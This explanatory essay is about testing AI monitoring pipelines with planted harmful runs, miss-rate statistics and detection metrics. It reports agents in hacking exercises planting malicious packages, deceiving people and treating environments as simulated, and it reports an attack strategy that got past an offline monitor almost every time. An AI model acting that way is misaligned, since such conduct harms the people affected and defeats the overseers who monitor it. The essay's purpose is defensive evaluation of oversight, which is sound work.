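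Anthropic's hacking exercises could supply such cases. They ran on a simulated internet, and the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. That is about 123 harmful runs from Mythos 5 alone, with no real victims. In 76% of them, the model appeared to treat the whole environment as simulated, so these runs would test whether the pipeline accepts that explanation. The evaluator would have to supply network logs and ownership records that make the target look real, because otherwise a careful reviewer could correctly dismiss the case.

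The planted runs should be mixed in with ordinary ones at different times of day. A small control team should know about them, as in the secret tests at banks, but the reviewers should not. Planting a finished transcript can test the filters and the reviewers, but only a live exercise can show how long it takes to page someone, decide whether to stop the run, and shut it down.

Small tests prove little. If the pipeline misses a share m of harmful runs, the chance of missing none in n independent trials is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

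m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Planted cases, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

An evaluator who wants to show a miss rate below 5% needs about 60 cases with no misses. A good pipeline that misses 2% of cases would pass that test only 30% of the time, so a larger test that allows a few misses is fairer. The cases must also differ from each other, because 60 copies of the same port sweep are closer to one trial than to 60.

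The bound also doesn't cover harm unlike the planted cases. Anthropic's broader monitor caught every invented transcript of dangerous behaviour. But a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's offline monitoring, and the best attack strategy got past that broader monitor almost every time. An agent that has strayed out of scope is probably easier to catch than one designed to evade the monitor, so the two need separate tests.

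Routine planted cases can also reveal that a monitor is off. ai.rud.is reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking dangerous biology requests were not running on traffic from outside contractors who rated the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they flagged, so about 133 million exchanges passed without any record of an alert. One planted request a day would have exposed the problem on the first day.

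Evaluators who design their own tests may avoid the cases they expect to fail. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, for example that monitors cover all internal use and would detect an agent operating without permission. They announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Their proposal deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking, so an evaluator would have to test separately whether a detected run stops.

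### What to record

Time to detection should be measured from the first out-of-scope action, because measuring from the alert can make a slow system look fast. AISI responded quickly to the Tor alert, for example, but that was three days after its agents first left their scope. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar makes a similar point, noting that the earliest incident the company had then disclosed went undetected for about three months. Average time to detection covers only the incidents somebody found, so it will look worse each time a search uncovers an old one, but this shouldn't discourage further searches.

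Evaluators need a separate precision figure for each type of alert. If 18 of 20 boundary alerts and 1 of 80 port-sweep alerts are real, precision is 90% for boundary alerts and about 1% for port-sweep alerts. The overall figure of 19% could lead an evaluator to raise the threshold for both.

The share of alerts dismissed at each stage is useful mainly when it changes. If reviewers go from dismissing 70% of alerts to 95% in a month, the first filter may have got worse, the agents may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Planted cases can help tell these explanations apart, since reviewers who are still reading should catch as many as before.

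Finally, the evaluator should record every dismissal that someone later reverses, including the original reason and the person or rule responsible. This record would include OpenAI's decision of 27 June. If the reason for most of these dismissals was "part of the test", the evaluator should stop accepting that reason without a scope entry. If the reasons vary but most of the dismissals happened at the end of long shifts, the evaluator has better grounds to suspect fatigue.
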